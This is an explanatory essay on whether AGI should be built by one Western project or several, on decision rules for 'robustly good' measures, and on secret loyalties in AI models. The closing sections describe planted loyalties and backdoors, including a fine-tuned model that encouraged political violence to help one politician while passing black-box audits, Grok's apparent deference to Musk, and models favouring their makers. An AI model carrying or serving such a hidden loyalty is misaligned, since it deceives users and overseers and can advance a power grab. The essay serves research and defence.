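# Measures that help whether AGI is built by one project or by many

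## One AGI project or several: why the better choice is uncertain

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. An AGI project is a public or private organisation that trains leading-edge AI with the aim of reaching AGI. Several exist, including the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some people want governments to merge these projects into one, which is called centralisation. Others think a merger would be dangerous. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, researchers at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, compared having one project with having several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and were unsure which is better.

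Their comparison depends on a few facts about how developers make AI models. Engineers train a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values, by feeding it text, code and images. A program measures the error in each output and adjusts the values to reduce it. The long first stage of training, pre-training, gives the model its general abilities, and shorter later stages, which include fine-tuning, shape how it behaves. The final values are called the model weights. Producing them takes enormous computing power ("compute"), but anyone who gains access to them can copy them onto a storage drive and will then have the model.

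A project also owns algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make training more effective, which are held in code, documents and people's heads. Two relevant aims of information security are confidentiality, which means that nobody steals the weights or insights, and integrity, which means that nobody secretly alters them, for example by tampering with training data so that the finished model behaves as an intruder wants. A project can achieve one and fail at the other, because an intruder can copy the weights without changing them or sabotage the model without stealing anything.

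### From state monopoly to open race

At one extreme, a government owns the only AGI project and forbids all others. In a public-private partnership, the state supplies money, security or data centres while companies do the research. There may be one project or several, depending on how many companies the state partners with. With less state involvement, several private companies compete under rules on testing and security. At the other extreme, they compete with hardly any rules.

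An international project is a monopoly that several governments share. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* gives an unusually concrete design for one, modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global communications satellite network. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that the chip supply chain depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and would ban all other frontier training runs on their territory. The draft treaty sets the threshold for this ban at 10^27 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps used to measure the size of a training run. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to carry ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its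 weights, would need two thirds, so the United States could block them but not pass them alone. Each founding member would hold part of the encrypted weights and have access to kill switches for the data centres.

Hadshar and Davidson ask whether one AGI project or several would be better in the West, rather than in the whole world. Their single project would in practice be American, and China would remain outside it as a rival. Much of the uncertainty they find comes from that rival.

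### Racing

When several projects compete, each risks falling behind if it spends time on safety testing. A merger would remove the competition among Western projects. Hadshar and Davidson accept this argument for centralisation but expect the gain to be smaller than it first appears. Teams inside a single project may still race one another. Regulators could also restrain separate companies without merging them, so it may be fairer to compare a merged project with reasonably regulated companies than with unregulated ones.

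Competition can also improve safety. Companies have an incentive to look for faults in a rival's system, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products to the extent that customers want them and can tell which are safer. Customers can notice when a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but they can hardly judge how a model will behave in a situation its developer never tested.

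How much the US needs to race China depends on the size of the American lead. Suppose, for illustration, that American developers are twelve months ahead. They could pause for six months when AI reaches roughly human level, spend the time on safety, and resume while still ahead. With a three-month lead, the same pause would put China ahead. Speeding up now could therefore reduce racing later. A single project would pool all the West's computing power, which should lengthen the lead.

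Several things could cancel or reverse that gain. China might centralise in response, and might do it more efficiently. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer independent teams would be trying out ideas. The Chinese government might try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips. A government that merged its companies to beat China would also find it hard to justify stopping. This last objection seems especially serious, because a lead improves safety only if whoever holds it is willing to slow down.

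Most of the stakes lie in the period between AI at about human level and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans. Hadshar and Davidson think that AI first threatens humanity's survival in that period, and that work on safety and governance is especially valuable then. Developers who are racing will find it hard to pause during it. Centralisation would probably reduce racing between Western companies, but it could increase or reduce racing with China.

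### Concentration of power

Here the direction of the effect is clear, and only its size is uncertain. A single project would have far more power than any one of several projects, which Hadshar and Davidson attribute to three changes.

If AGI development is consolidated into one project, that project gets its former competitors' computing power and staff. It also faces less scrutiny, since rival developers are among the few people with both the expertise to spot malpractice and a motive to expose it. Outsiders lose access to the best models, because companies that compete for customers have to sell good models soon and cheaply, whereas a monopoly can keep its best systems for itself. The project also moves closer to the government, because the president has limited attention and one project can get more of it than each of five could. The project then gains resources that have nothing to do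 with AI, and two centres of power become less independent of each other.

In the extreme case, the danger is a coup. A small group inside the project or the government could have sole access to the most advanced systems. The group could also give those systems a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to advance a particular actor's interests, and fewer outsiders would be able to discover it.

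Good design could soften all of this. A government could let many companies fine-tune the project's models and compete to sell access to them. It could require the project to be open about its capabilities and risk assessments, and bar it from political lobbying or investing in media companies. In one version that Hadshar and Davidson describe, the project does only pre-training and safety testing, and must share models close to its best with private firms. They caution that such limits are only policy. A company that stops serving its customers loses them to a rival, but a monopoly can ignore its charter unless somebody strong enough enforces it. They had seen no plan that came close to solving this problem.

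The merger's effect also depends on what would happen without it. If one company would pull far ahead of the others anyway, centralising makes less difference.

### Information security

A single project would have fewer security systems that can fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would also have more money for protection than any of its predecessors, and probably access to the government's best security. Other things being equal, its model weights would be harder to steal.

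Merging the companies into one project might not improve security, though. The only Western AGI project would be the most valuable target in the world, so attackers might strike it earlier and with greater force. A project much larger than the companies it replaced could also be more exposed than they were, because every additional employee and building gives attackers another way in. Separate companies could become more secure without merging. Hadshar and Davidson point out that the US government could provide strong security to all of them or legally require it, and that research could reduce the cost.

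They argue that centralisation is more likely to help against proliferation, the spread of dangerous models to criminals or minor states, than to stop China from stealing them. Better protection shuts out weaker attackers, but China has the skill to attack a hard target, and centralisation would give it a stronger motive.

### A tentative verdict

Hadshar and Davidson's firmest conclusion is that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. Their best guess is that it is probably bad on balance, because it concentrates power to an extreme degree and its benefits look too uncertain to justify that. They expect China to speed up in response, they think regulation could curb the worst racing between Western companies, and they believe the US government is able and willing to ensure that several projects are secure. They also think that the difference between good and bad versions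 of each structure matters more than the number of projects.

These arguments do not rest on measurements. The authors call their work a rough research note and did not model how the risks trade off against each other. They also acknowledge several ways they might be wrong. Adequate security may be possible only for a single project, and they say they are not security experts. Regulation of such a young field may fail. China may lack the chips to respond, in which case a merger would lengthen the American lead. Someone may also design a single project that shares its models and resists a coup.

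The choice also depends on how likely one thinks AI is to escape human control. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with aims its developers did not intend) below 10%, and note that many of their colleagues put it higher. Someone who puts it at 50% and believes a single project would be more careful could accept everything they say about concentrated power and still favor a merger. Political constraints could also affect the choice, since the best version of one structure may be politically achievable when only poor versions of the other are. But good versions of both depend heavily on a competent US government, and a government that could not regulate five companies would probably not run a single project well.

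Even within Forethought, the question is not settled. Its note on an international project tentatively favours a monopoly, provided that a coalition of democracies holds it, because a monopoly gives its holders room to slow down at the critical time. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) adds that if AI progress accelerates sharply enough, the first project to reach AGI could become a de facto world government, and it would then matter a great deal how many countries have a say in it. Yet the international plan's author lists bureaucracy and concentration of power among his doubts. He has become more hesitant since writing it, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to make AI systems do what their developers intend.

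### Whether a single project is coming anyway

Some advocates of centralisation don't compare one project with several. They argue that a single project is inevitable, so it is best to start early and build a good one. Hadshar and Davidson agree that an early, well-designed project would be better than a late, bad one, but they reject the claim that a single project is inevitable.

One argument that a single AGI project is inevitable is that training runs will become so expensive that only one organisation can afford them. Let R be the total revenue from AGI and C the cost of a project at the leading edge. If n projects split the revenue equally, each receives R/n and covers its costs as long as R/n is at least C. The market can therefore support up to R/C projects, and cost alone forces the number down to one only when R is less than 2C. Antitrust law also discourages monopoly, and competition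 may produce enough innovation to offset the duplicated spending.

The calculation assumes that R stays the same when a second project enters, which is optimistic because competitors cut prices. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) argue that today's companies already face this pressure. The best models perform much alike, lose their value within months, and compete with free Chinese and open-source alternatives that are only a few months behind. If they are right, the market has room for fewer projects than the calculation suggests. However, the free alternatives also make it harder for any one company to end up alone.

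Another argument is that the leading project will pull far ahead of the rest. Once AI does the work of AI researchers, each model helps build a better one, and the leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all its rivals. Hadshar and Davidson take this seriously but think governments can prevent it. Outside overseers could watch how the leader trains and uses its models. Regulators could make the leader sell cheap access to models near its best. To limit its lead, they could also make it sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. All these remedies need a government that can force the most powerful company in the world to comply, and that does so before the gap opens.

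The last argument is that national security will require the US government to take over. Hadshar and Davidson expect the government to be deeply involved, but it buys fighter aircraft from private contractors and could deal with AI developers in the same way.

### The argument over ownership in 2026

Two years later, several companies still share the lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) describes something close to the open race, with a handful of unencumbered companies competing for market share and investors' money. Their leaders have begun to ask for limits. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower progress in September, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he warned of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that development needs to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals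 found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a plan that would keep the companies separate. It assumes that a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI, and it proposes laws for them: compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI may be used to improve AI. Bolt (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*, reported that Amodei is nevertheless uneasy about private companies building the technology at all, and that he prefers joint governance to government control alone.

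Others want to change who owns the companies. On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on the largest AI companies. The stock would go into a public fund worth an estimated $7 trillion. The president would nominate seven commissioners from a bipartisan list, and the Senate would confirm them. They would vote the shares and could block decisions they judged harmful to the public. The bill would give all these companies the same half-owner without merging them. This could reduce the independence that Hadshar and Davidson value in separate projects, even if the number of projects stayed the same.

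Schneier and Nathan Sanders go further. They want the government to turn the research side of OpenAI and Anthropic into something like the national laboratories and run the data centres like public utilities, but only if investors abandon the two companies. Investors showed no sign of abandoning Anthropic in September, when Karpf described it as preparing to sell shares to the public after two profitable quarters in a row. Even a rescue of both companies would leave Google and others in private hands. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman sets no such condition. He likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction that should not be left to oligarchs.

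Milder versions have support in unexpected places. Altman told Senator Sanders that he backed the principle of a public stake but could not accept 50%, according to Euronews (2026). OpenAI had proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April, as the American Action Forum recounts, and by July it was reportedly considering giving the government a 5% stake, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*. President Trump has hinted that he likes the idea of public stakes, Ma (2026) reported, while his former AI adviser David Sacks opposes the Sanders bill. The federal government already owns stakes in private companies, and CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* names the chipmaker Nvidia as a possible next holding. A stake need not bring control, and a writer for Tech Policy Press suggests small, non-voting stakes in companies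 that benefit from public contracts or computing power.

The opposition comes mainly from free-market advocates. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), rejects both "hard" nationalisation (outright ownership) and "soft" nationalisation (equity stakes and profit-sharing). He argues that firms in a market discover which ideas work by trying them, and that officials who part-own the firms would end up choosing the winners. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. The Cato Institute (2026) makes a point closer to Hadshar and Davidson's worry: once the government holds shares, the remaining dispute is over who gets to use that power and for what. Progressives are already planning what they would do with the government's holdings after the 2028 election, according to Mueller's *Trump turned the government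 into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (2026).

Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, thinks the advocates of nationalisation have the momentum. He may be right, but a public stake, a national laboratory and a merger of every Western project are very different outcomes. Neither the Sanders bill nor the plan from Schneier and Nathan Sanders would produce such a merger.

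Since nobody knows whether one project or several will build AGI, or which would be better, Hadshar and Davidson propose work on measures that do more good than harm in either case. Their two examples are robust processes that prevent AI systems from having secret loyalties, and research and development to improve information security.

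## What makes a measure robustly good

In their note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson call such measures "robustly good, whether there are one or multiple AGI projects". They leave the phrase undefined, but it is easy to make exact. Let s be the structure, meaning whether AGI development is in the hands of one project or of several. Let V(m, s) be the value of a measure m under structure s: how much better things go with the measure than without it, after subtracting its costs and any harm it does. A negative V means that the measure does more harm than good. The measure is robustly good if

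V(m, one) > 0 and V(m, several) > 0.

A structure-specific measure, by contrast, helps under one structure and has a V of about zero, or exactly zero, under the other.

V compares the measure with doing nothing, so the measure's costs don't include the good that the same money might have done elsewhere. If they did, a measure worth 3 under both structures would fail if the same money could fund one worth 5. V also puts very different harms on a single scale. For example, Hadshar and Davidson ask whether it would be better for the United States to be more likely to beat China but also more likely to become a dictatorship. Two people who answer differently may disagree about whether V is positive even if they agree on all the facts.

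Researchers who study decisions often use "robust" in a wider sense. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed a method called robust decision making at the research institute RAND and set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). It is meant for deep uncertainty, where decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the outcomes are or how to value them. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) describes the aim as policies that "work well no matter what happens". A computer generates many plausible futures, and analysts search them for cases in which a proposed strategy fails. They count a strategy as robust if it performs reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of futures and by several standards of value.

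The definition above requires much less. It varies only the number of projects. V averages over everything else, such as how soon AGI arrives, how advanced China's AI is and who is in government, so a robustly good measure can still turn out badly.

### Better than nothing at any odds

Write p for the probability that there will be one project. The expected value of a measure is the average of its two values, weighted by how likely each structure is:

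p × V(m, one) + (1 − p) × V(m, several).

If both values are positive, the average is positive whatever p is. People who are sure a merger is coming, or sure it isn't, can therefore agree that the measure is better than nothing.

The statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, calls this kind of reasoning the sure-thing principle. In his example, a businessman is considering buying a property and believes that the next presidential election affects how attractive it is. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would, so he should buy now without knowing who will win. Savage knew of almost no other decision principle that people accept so readily, though he added that it all too seldom settles a decision.

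The principle is also of little help here. It supports a robustly good measure over doing nothing, but people with limited money and time have to choose between measures.

### Four imaginary measures

The table gives invented values for four measures that cost the same. The last two columns show each measure's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best one on the list under that structure.

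| Measure | Value, one project | Value, several projects | Expected value at even odds | Regret, one project | Regret, several projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 8 | 4 |
| D | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| E | −3 | 9 | 3 | 11 | 0 |

Only A is robustly good. C and D are structure-specific because each achieves nothing under one of the structures, though neither ever does harm. E is the best measure on the list if there are several projects, but it is harmful if there is only one.

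In Savage's terms, one act dominates another if it is at least as good in every possible state of the world. No measure in the table dominates any other, because whichever of two measures does better under one project does worse under several. A, C and D all dominate doing nothing. C and D sometimes help and never hurt, but they are not robustly good, because a robustly good measure must help under both structures.

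Savage's own theory ranks acts by expected value, using whatever probabilities the person choosing believes. At even odds this favours D, which has an expected value of 4, against 3.5 for A. RAND's study recommends asking how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion of such a calculation. Here, D has the highest expected value if the chance of a single project is above 45%, and E does if it is below. A shift of just over five percentage points from even odds would therefore replace D with E, which does harm under one project, and few people could defend their estimate of this chance to within five points.

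A never has the highest expected value, whatever the odds. But it protects against misjudging the odds, because its expected value always lies between 3 and 4, while D's ranges from 0 to 8 and E's from −3 to 9. Someone who puts the chance of a single project at 60% and chooses D expects a value of 4.8. If the true chance is 20%, D's expected value is only 1.6, while A's is 3.2.

Choosing A, the robust measure, sacrifices more value the more confidently we can predict whether one project or many will build AGI. At a 45% chance of a single project, A is worth 3.45 and D and E are each worth 3.6, so choosing A loses only 0.15. At a 90% chance, A is worth 3.9 and D is worth 7.2, so choosing A loses 3.3.

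### Regret and its trouble with menus

Some rules for choosing need no probabilities. Savage examines one that the statistician Abraham Wald developed, which is to choose the act whose largest regret is smallest. The regret of a measure m under structure s is the highest V that any available measure achieves under s, minus V(m, s). Under one project, the best available value is 8, from D, so A's regret is 8 − 4 = 4. Under several projects, the best is 9, from E, so A's regret is 9 − 3 = 6. A's largest regret is therefore 6, compared with 8 for C, 9 for D and 11 for E, so the rule selects A.

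(Savage himself preferred the word "loss". "Regret" seemed to him too emotional, and it suggests that the person eventually learns what they missed.)

However, A wins under this rule only because D is on the list, even though nobody would choose D. Without D, the best available value under one project drops from 8 to 4. A's regrets become 0 and 6, C's become 4 and 4, and E's become 7 and 0, so the rule selects C. Savage credits this objection to Herman Chernoff and compares the rule's behavior to that of a customer who hears that the butcher has goose and therefore asks for duck instead of chicken. He concluded that the rule is at best a rule of thumb, and in the preface to the second edition he listed it among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

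RAND's method also measures robustness by regret, which is how far an option falls short of the best one on the list. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) object to this in *Tough enough?* because anyone can split a policy into a dozen slightly different versions, so the length of the list is largely arbitrary and a sound choice should not depend on it. They would instead ask whether an option clears a fixed threshold. They add that this suits decisions about catastrophes, since a climate disaster that makes the planet uninhabitable is a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it.

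The requirement that V be above zero under both structures is a fixed threshold of this kind, so A passes whether or not D is on the list.

Mogensen and Thorstad also raise a problem for robustness. Saying that a strategy does well in "most" futures requires some way of measuring how many futures there are of each kind, which looks a lot like the probabilities that the method was supposed to do without. The problem doesn't arise with only two structures, because the definition requires success under both. But a measure then fails the test if it does badly under either structure, however unlikely that structure is. A measure worth −0.1 under one project and 100 under several is not robustly good, yet it would be foolish to reject it for that reason if a single project were very unlikely. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence against a measure when the harm is slight and the possible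 gain is large.

### Combining measures, or waiting

Wald's theory allows mixed acts, in which a person chooses by flipping a weighted coin. Choosing D with 65% probability and E with 35% gives an average of 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 3 = 4.15 under one project and 0.35 × 9 = 3.15 under several. On average, this mixture is better than A under both structures. A 55/45 mixture also lowers the largest regret to 4.95, compared with 6 for A.

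Few governments would choose AI policy at random, but a funder could divide its budget between the two measures in the same proportions. If each measure's effects were proportional to the money spent on it, the package would deliver 4.15 or 3.15 for certain. The package would then pass the test and dominate A, even though each of the two measures fails the test by itself. Many measures cannot be divided like this, since half a treaty or half a law may achieve nothing. Still, it makes sense to apply the definition to packages as well as to single measures.

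Another possibility is to wait. Robust strategies in RAND's sense are often adaptive, meaning that their designers plan to change course as they learn more and decide in advance which signs to watch for. Someone who could wait until the number of projects was clear, and then choose between D and E, would get 8 under one project, compared with 4 from A, or 9 under several, compared with 3 from A. That works only if D and E are still effective when they start late. A measure that takes years to develop may have to start before anyone knows how many projects there will be, in which case A has an advantage.

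Being robustly good is a reason to want a measure, but not necessarily to put it first, because something else may be a better bet.

### When a measure changes the structure

The calculations so far have assumed that the measure does not change p, and the sure-thing principle depends on that assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates this with a smoker deciding whether to quit. If she enjoys smoking, she might reason that she would rather smoke if her life will be long, and also if it will be short, so she should carry on. The reasoning fails because smoking makes a short life more likely.

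A measure can fail in the same way. Imagine a compulsory safety test that is useful under either structure but costs so much that only the richest company can afford it. The test would then push the industry towards a single project. Let p be the chance of a single project without the measure and q the chance with it. Let G be how much better the world would be under one project than under several if nobody adopted the measure; G is negative if one project would be worse. The measure's total effect is

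q × V(m, one) + (1 − q) × V(m, several) + (q − p) × G.

If the test has the same values as A, 4 and 3, and raises the chance of a single project from 50% to 75%, the first two terms add up to 3.75. If a single project would make the world worse by 20, the last term is 0.25 × (−20) = −5. The total is then −1.25, so the test does harm overall even though it does good under each structure. If a single project would make the world better by 20, the total is 8.75.

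Nobody knows whether G is positive or negative, which is why robustly good measures are worth looking for. Any measure that noticeably shifts the odds of one project rather than many reopens the dispute about centralisation. RAND's study distinguishes shaping actions, which influence which future arrives, from hedging actions, which reduce the damage if a bad one does. A robustly good measure is appealing because it hedges against being wrong about the structure, and it loses much of that appeal if it also shapes the structure.

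Savage's theory can handle such cases only if we describe the possible states differently. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the smoker's states would have to describe how her body reacts to smoking, which her choice does not affect, and leave out her lifespan. Here the states might be that the government will merge the projects whatever happens, that it never will, and that it will do so only if the measure passes. A measure that looks good in the first two states may be terrible in the third. The formula above takes a simpler approach, similar to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory, and lets the probability of each structure depend on the measure.

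### When the benefits are very unequal

The definition depends only on the sign of V. A measure worth 40 under several projects and 0.1 under one meets the definition of robustly good, but in practice it is a structure-specific measure. The 0.1 is also hard to trust, because if the estimate could be off by 1 in either direction, the true value might well be negative.

It helps to compare each value with what was achievable. RAND's study uses relative regret, which is the regret divided by the best result available in that future. In the study's example, falling $100 short matters more when the best strategy earns $200 than when it earns $1,000,000. A misses half of the achievable benefit under one project (4 out of 8) and two thirds of it under several (6 out of 9). Like ordinary regret, relative regret depends on the list of options, so it is better suited to describing a measure than to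 deciding whether it passes.

### When the wrong people benefit

A single project might answer to the courts and the legislature, or it might give unchecked power to a few people. V(m, one) averages over both cases, so it can hide a large difference between them.

Suppose A is worth 10 under a single project that is accountable and −5 under one whose leaders want to seize power. If the project has a 60% chance of being accountable, A's value under one project is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4, as in the table. If that chance falls below one third, the value becomes negative and A is no longer robustly good. Better methods for making AI systems follow instructions could fit this pattern, because they would be as useful to a would-be dictator as to an elected government.

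Whether AGI is built by one project or by several, a good version of either structure depends on a competent US government. If the government does its job badly, a measure that strengthens whoever is in charge could become harmful under both structures. Testing a measure under each structure does not protect against this, so the measure also needs a separate test against bad leadership.

### Questions for any proposed measure

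Anyone who proposes a measure as robustly good should be able to answer these questions:

1. How exactly does the measure help if there is one project, and how does it help if there are several? Would people who weigh the risks differently agree that it does more good than harm in each case?
2. Does adopting the measure make a single project more likely or less likely?
3. How large is the benefit under each structure, and is the smaller benefit clearly above zero?
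4. What does the measure do if the people who control a project, or the government that oversees it, abuse their power?

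## What a secret loyalty is

One of the two measures that Hadshar and Davidson propose is a set of processes to keep secret loyalties out of AI systems. The fullest definition of a secret loyalty comes from Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, which Davidson co-wrote. According to their summary of that paper, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a model has a secret loyalty when someone has "intentionally caused" it to advance a specific actor's interests and has not disclosed this to "operators, auditors, users, or other affected parties". That actor is called the principal, and operators are the businesses and agencies that build services on a model.

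Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) compares such a model to a human spy, who appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else.

### Intended, specific and undisclosed

Whether a model has a secret loyalty depends partly on what the people who made it intended. If two models had identical weights, but one developer planted the favouritism and the other introduced it by accident, only the first model would have a secret loyalty. Tests can show that a model favours someone, but proving a secret loyalty also requires evidence of how the favouritism got there, such as training data, access logs or messages between staff. The person who plants the loyalty may not be the principal. For example, an admirer could plant a loyalty to a politician who knows nothing about it.

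The abstract of the paper by Kwon and colleagues gives a shorter definition, which covers any model whose outputs advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure, whether or not anyone intended it. This definition makes sense for protecting users, since accidental favouritism can do them the same harm. For deterring wrongdoing, the longer definition makes more sense because it requires intention, and the threat of punishment cannot prevent accidents.

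The principal can be a person, a company or a state. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* (2026) adds that it can be an office, such as the US presidency, and distinguishes serving someone from agreeing with them. Suppose the principal cares about animal welfare. A model that cares about animal welfare for its own sake will often help the principal, but it isn't loyal. A loyal model promotes animal welfare only because the principal wants it, and would stop if the principal lost interest.

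The requirement that the loyalty be undisclosed is the least clear, because the definition lists several groups without specifying how many of them must be unaware of it. If one unaware group is enough, a shop's chatbot with confidential instructions to recommend the shop's own brand has a secret loyalty. If every group must be unaware, a loyalty stops being secret once one auditor knows about it, even if the principal has bribed that auditor to stay quiet. A more workable test is to call a loyalty secret if no one who is independent of the principal and able to get it removed knows about it.

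### How widely a loyalty activates, and how freely the model acts

Kwon and colleagues sort secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of circumstances in which the loyalty affects what the model does. Action-space breadth is how much the model decides for itself. The table gives an invented example for each combination of extremes.

| | The model does one fixed thing | The model chooses what to do |
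|---|---|---|
| **Active only on a narrow trigger** | When a program contains a certain phrase, the model adds a security hole that the principal knows how to exploit. | When someone enters a password, the model starts doing whatever it thinks would help the principal most. |
| **Active whenever the model sees an opening** | The model checks whether each document it handles would be valuable to the principal. If so, it sends a copy to one particular address. | The model looks for openings in all its work. It may slant a report, delay a rival's project or do nothing for a year. |

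The first deliberately built example is close to the top left of the table. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of an openly available model to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, when the user already held extreme views and acting on them would help one particular politician. Otherwise, the models behaved like ordinary assistants. The trigger is a type of situation rather than a password, so it is somewhat broader than the trigger in the table, but the model still does only one kind of thing. The research agenda lists as an open question whether anyone can build the kind at the bottom right with current methods.

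### Backdoors, bias, accidents and open loyalties

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model behave in a certain way when it meets a certain trigger, both chosen in advance by the attacker. As Kwon (2026) explains in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, someone who plants a loyalty instead supplies a goal, and the model works out how to pursue it. To do that, the model has to represent who the principal is and what they want, recognise opportunities, weigh the risk of discovery and pick a suitable action. The two categories overlap at the top left of the table, where a loyalty is a backdoor that serves a particular principal.

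A secret loyalty is probably harder to train than a backdoor. Kwon cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a simple backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters (adjustable values), however much other data the models were trained on. Lamerton and Roger trained an ordinary backdoor for comparison, and it worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 examples, while their loyalty took much longer to install. Broader kinds of loyalty would presumably take longer still, though nobody has measured this.

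Political bias favours a set of views rather than a particular actor. A model with a left-wing slant helps many politicians a little and would stop helping one who moved to the right, whereas a model loyal to that politician would go on helping her. In practice the difference can be small. A cruder version of Lamerton and Roger's model also favoured some politicians who resembled the principal, so it was closer to a partisan bias than a loyalty.

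Unlike misalignment that emerges by accident, a secret loyalty is planted by a person. That person can study the developer's tests and adapt to them, but has to get into the training process, may leave traces there, and risks their career and freedom. The content of the goal matters too. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* contrasts a loyal model with one whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip maker could kill everyone, whereas the loyal model needs its principal alive and most of the principal's world intact. The loyal model also has a powerful human's support.

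If the training instils some other goal by mistake, the attacker may hand power to AI systems that are loyal to nobody, which would hurt everyone.

An open loyalty is one the developer admits to. Developers publish documents about how their models should behave, such as *Claude's Constitution* by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), which sets out the values Anthropic intends its model Claude to have. If such a document told the model to put the company's chief executive first, customers could leave, journalists could object and legislators could forbid it. Kwon and colleagues think these pressures may be able to deal with open loyalties, but that secret ones need technical defences because their makers design them to escape scrutiny.

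Open loyalties can still be very dangerous. A head of state who replaced soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obeyed only him might not need secrecy. Forethought points out that a chief executive could use openly obedient AI systems to build secretly loyal ones. Processes that detect secret loyalties would do nothing about the head of state, and would address the chief executive's plan only at its last step, when the secretly loyal systems are built.

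### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025, users of Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this at his first attempt (*Grok*, 2025). He asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. It searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject and replied "Israel". In another user's test, it searched for its own earlier statements instead and replied "Palestine". When Willison asked which side "one" should support, it compared the arguments at length.

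Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation, told the model to look for sources representing all sides and did not tell it to consult Musk. xAI explained that the model reasons that an AI has no opinions but that xAI made it, so it looks for what the company or Musk has said. xAI added a line to the prompt requiring "independent analysis". The Decoder (2025) reported that the company also said the behaviour was against its policy and promised to fix the underlying model.

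If that explanation is right, Grok did not have a secret loyalty under the longer definition, because nobody intended the behaviour. Willison, too, thought there was a good chance it was unintended. The other two parts of the definition fit only loosely. Repeating a man's opinions does not necessarily advance his interests. Grok also showed users its searches, although xAI had not documented the behaviour, as a critic cited by Fortune (2025) complained. Intention is hard to judge from outside in a case like this, because the public has little to go on except xAI's word.

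An earlier episode fits the definition better. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) recounts that in February 2025 xAI's head of engineering said Grok's system prompt had been changed to block sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The instruction was deliberate and protected two named people. But it was in the prompt rather than the weights, so anyone with access to the prompt could read and delete it.

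### Models that play down their makers' scandals

Finke and Casper also looked for a much subtler kind of favouritism. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 models, three from each company, to discuss them. The requests followed 25 templates for tasks such as summarising the story or judging whether it was a reason to boycott the company or replace its leaders. Other AI models graded the language, content and completeness of each answer from 1 to 5, giving higher grades to answers that were kinder to the company.

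Some companies' scandals are worse than others', and some models are kinder about everybody. To allow for this, Finke and Casper treated each score as a sum:

score = average + model effect + story effect + grader effect + template effect + θ × c + random variation

Here c is ½ if the story is about the model's own maker and −½ if it is about another company. θ measures how much more favourably models answer about their own maker than about other companies, after adjusting for everything else in the calculation. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 would mean wholly favourable answers about the model's own maker and wholly unfavourable ones about other companies.

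Finke and Casper found that models from four companies favoured their makers. θ was 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI. Chance would produce results this strong less than once in 100,000 times. xAI's figure equals about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale. They found no such effect for Alibaba, Meta or Google. Adjusting for each model's knowledge cutoff barely changed the results.

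A user would not notice a bias of this size in a single conversation. The bias also conflicts with rules that some of the companies have published. OpenAI's rules, for example, forbid its models from steering users through selective emphasis.

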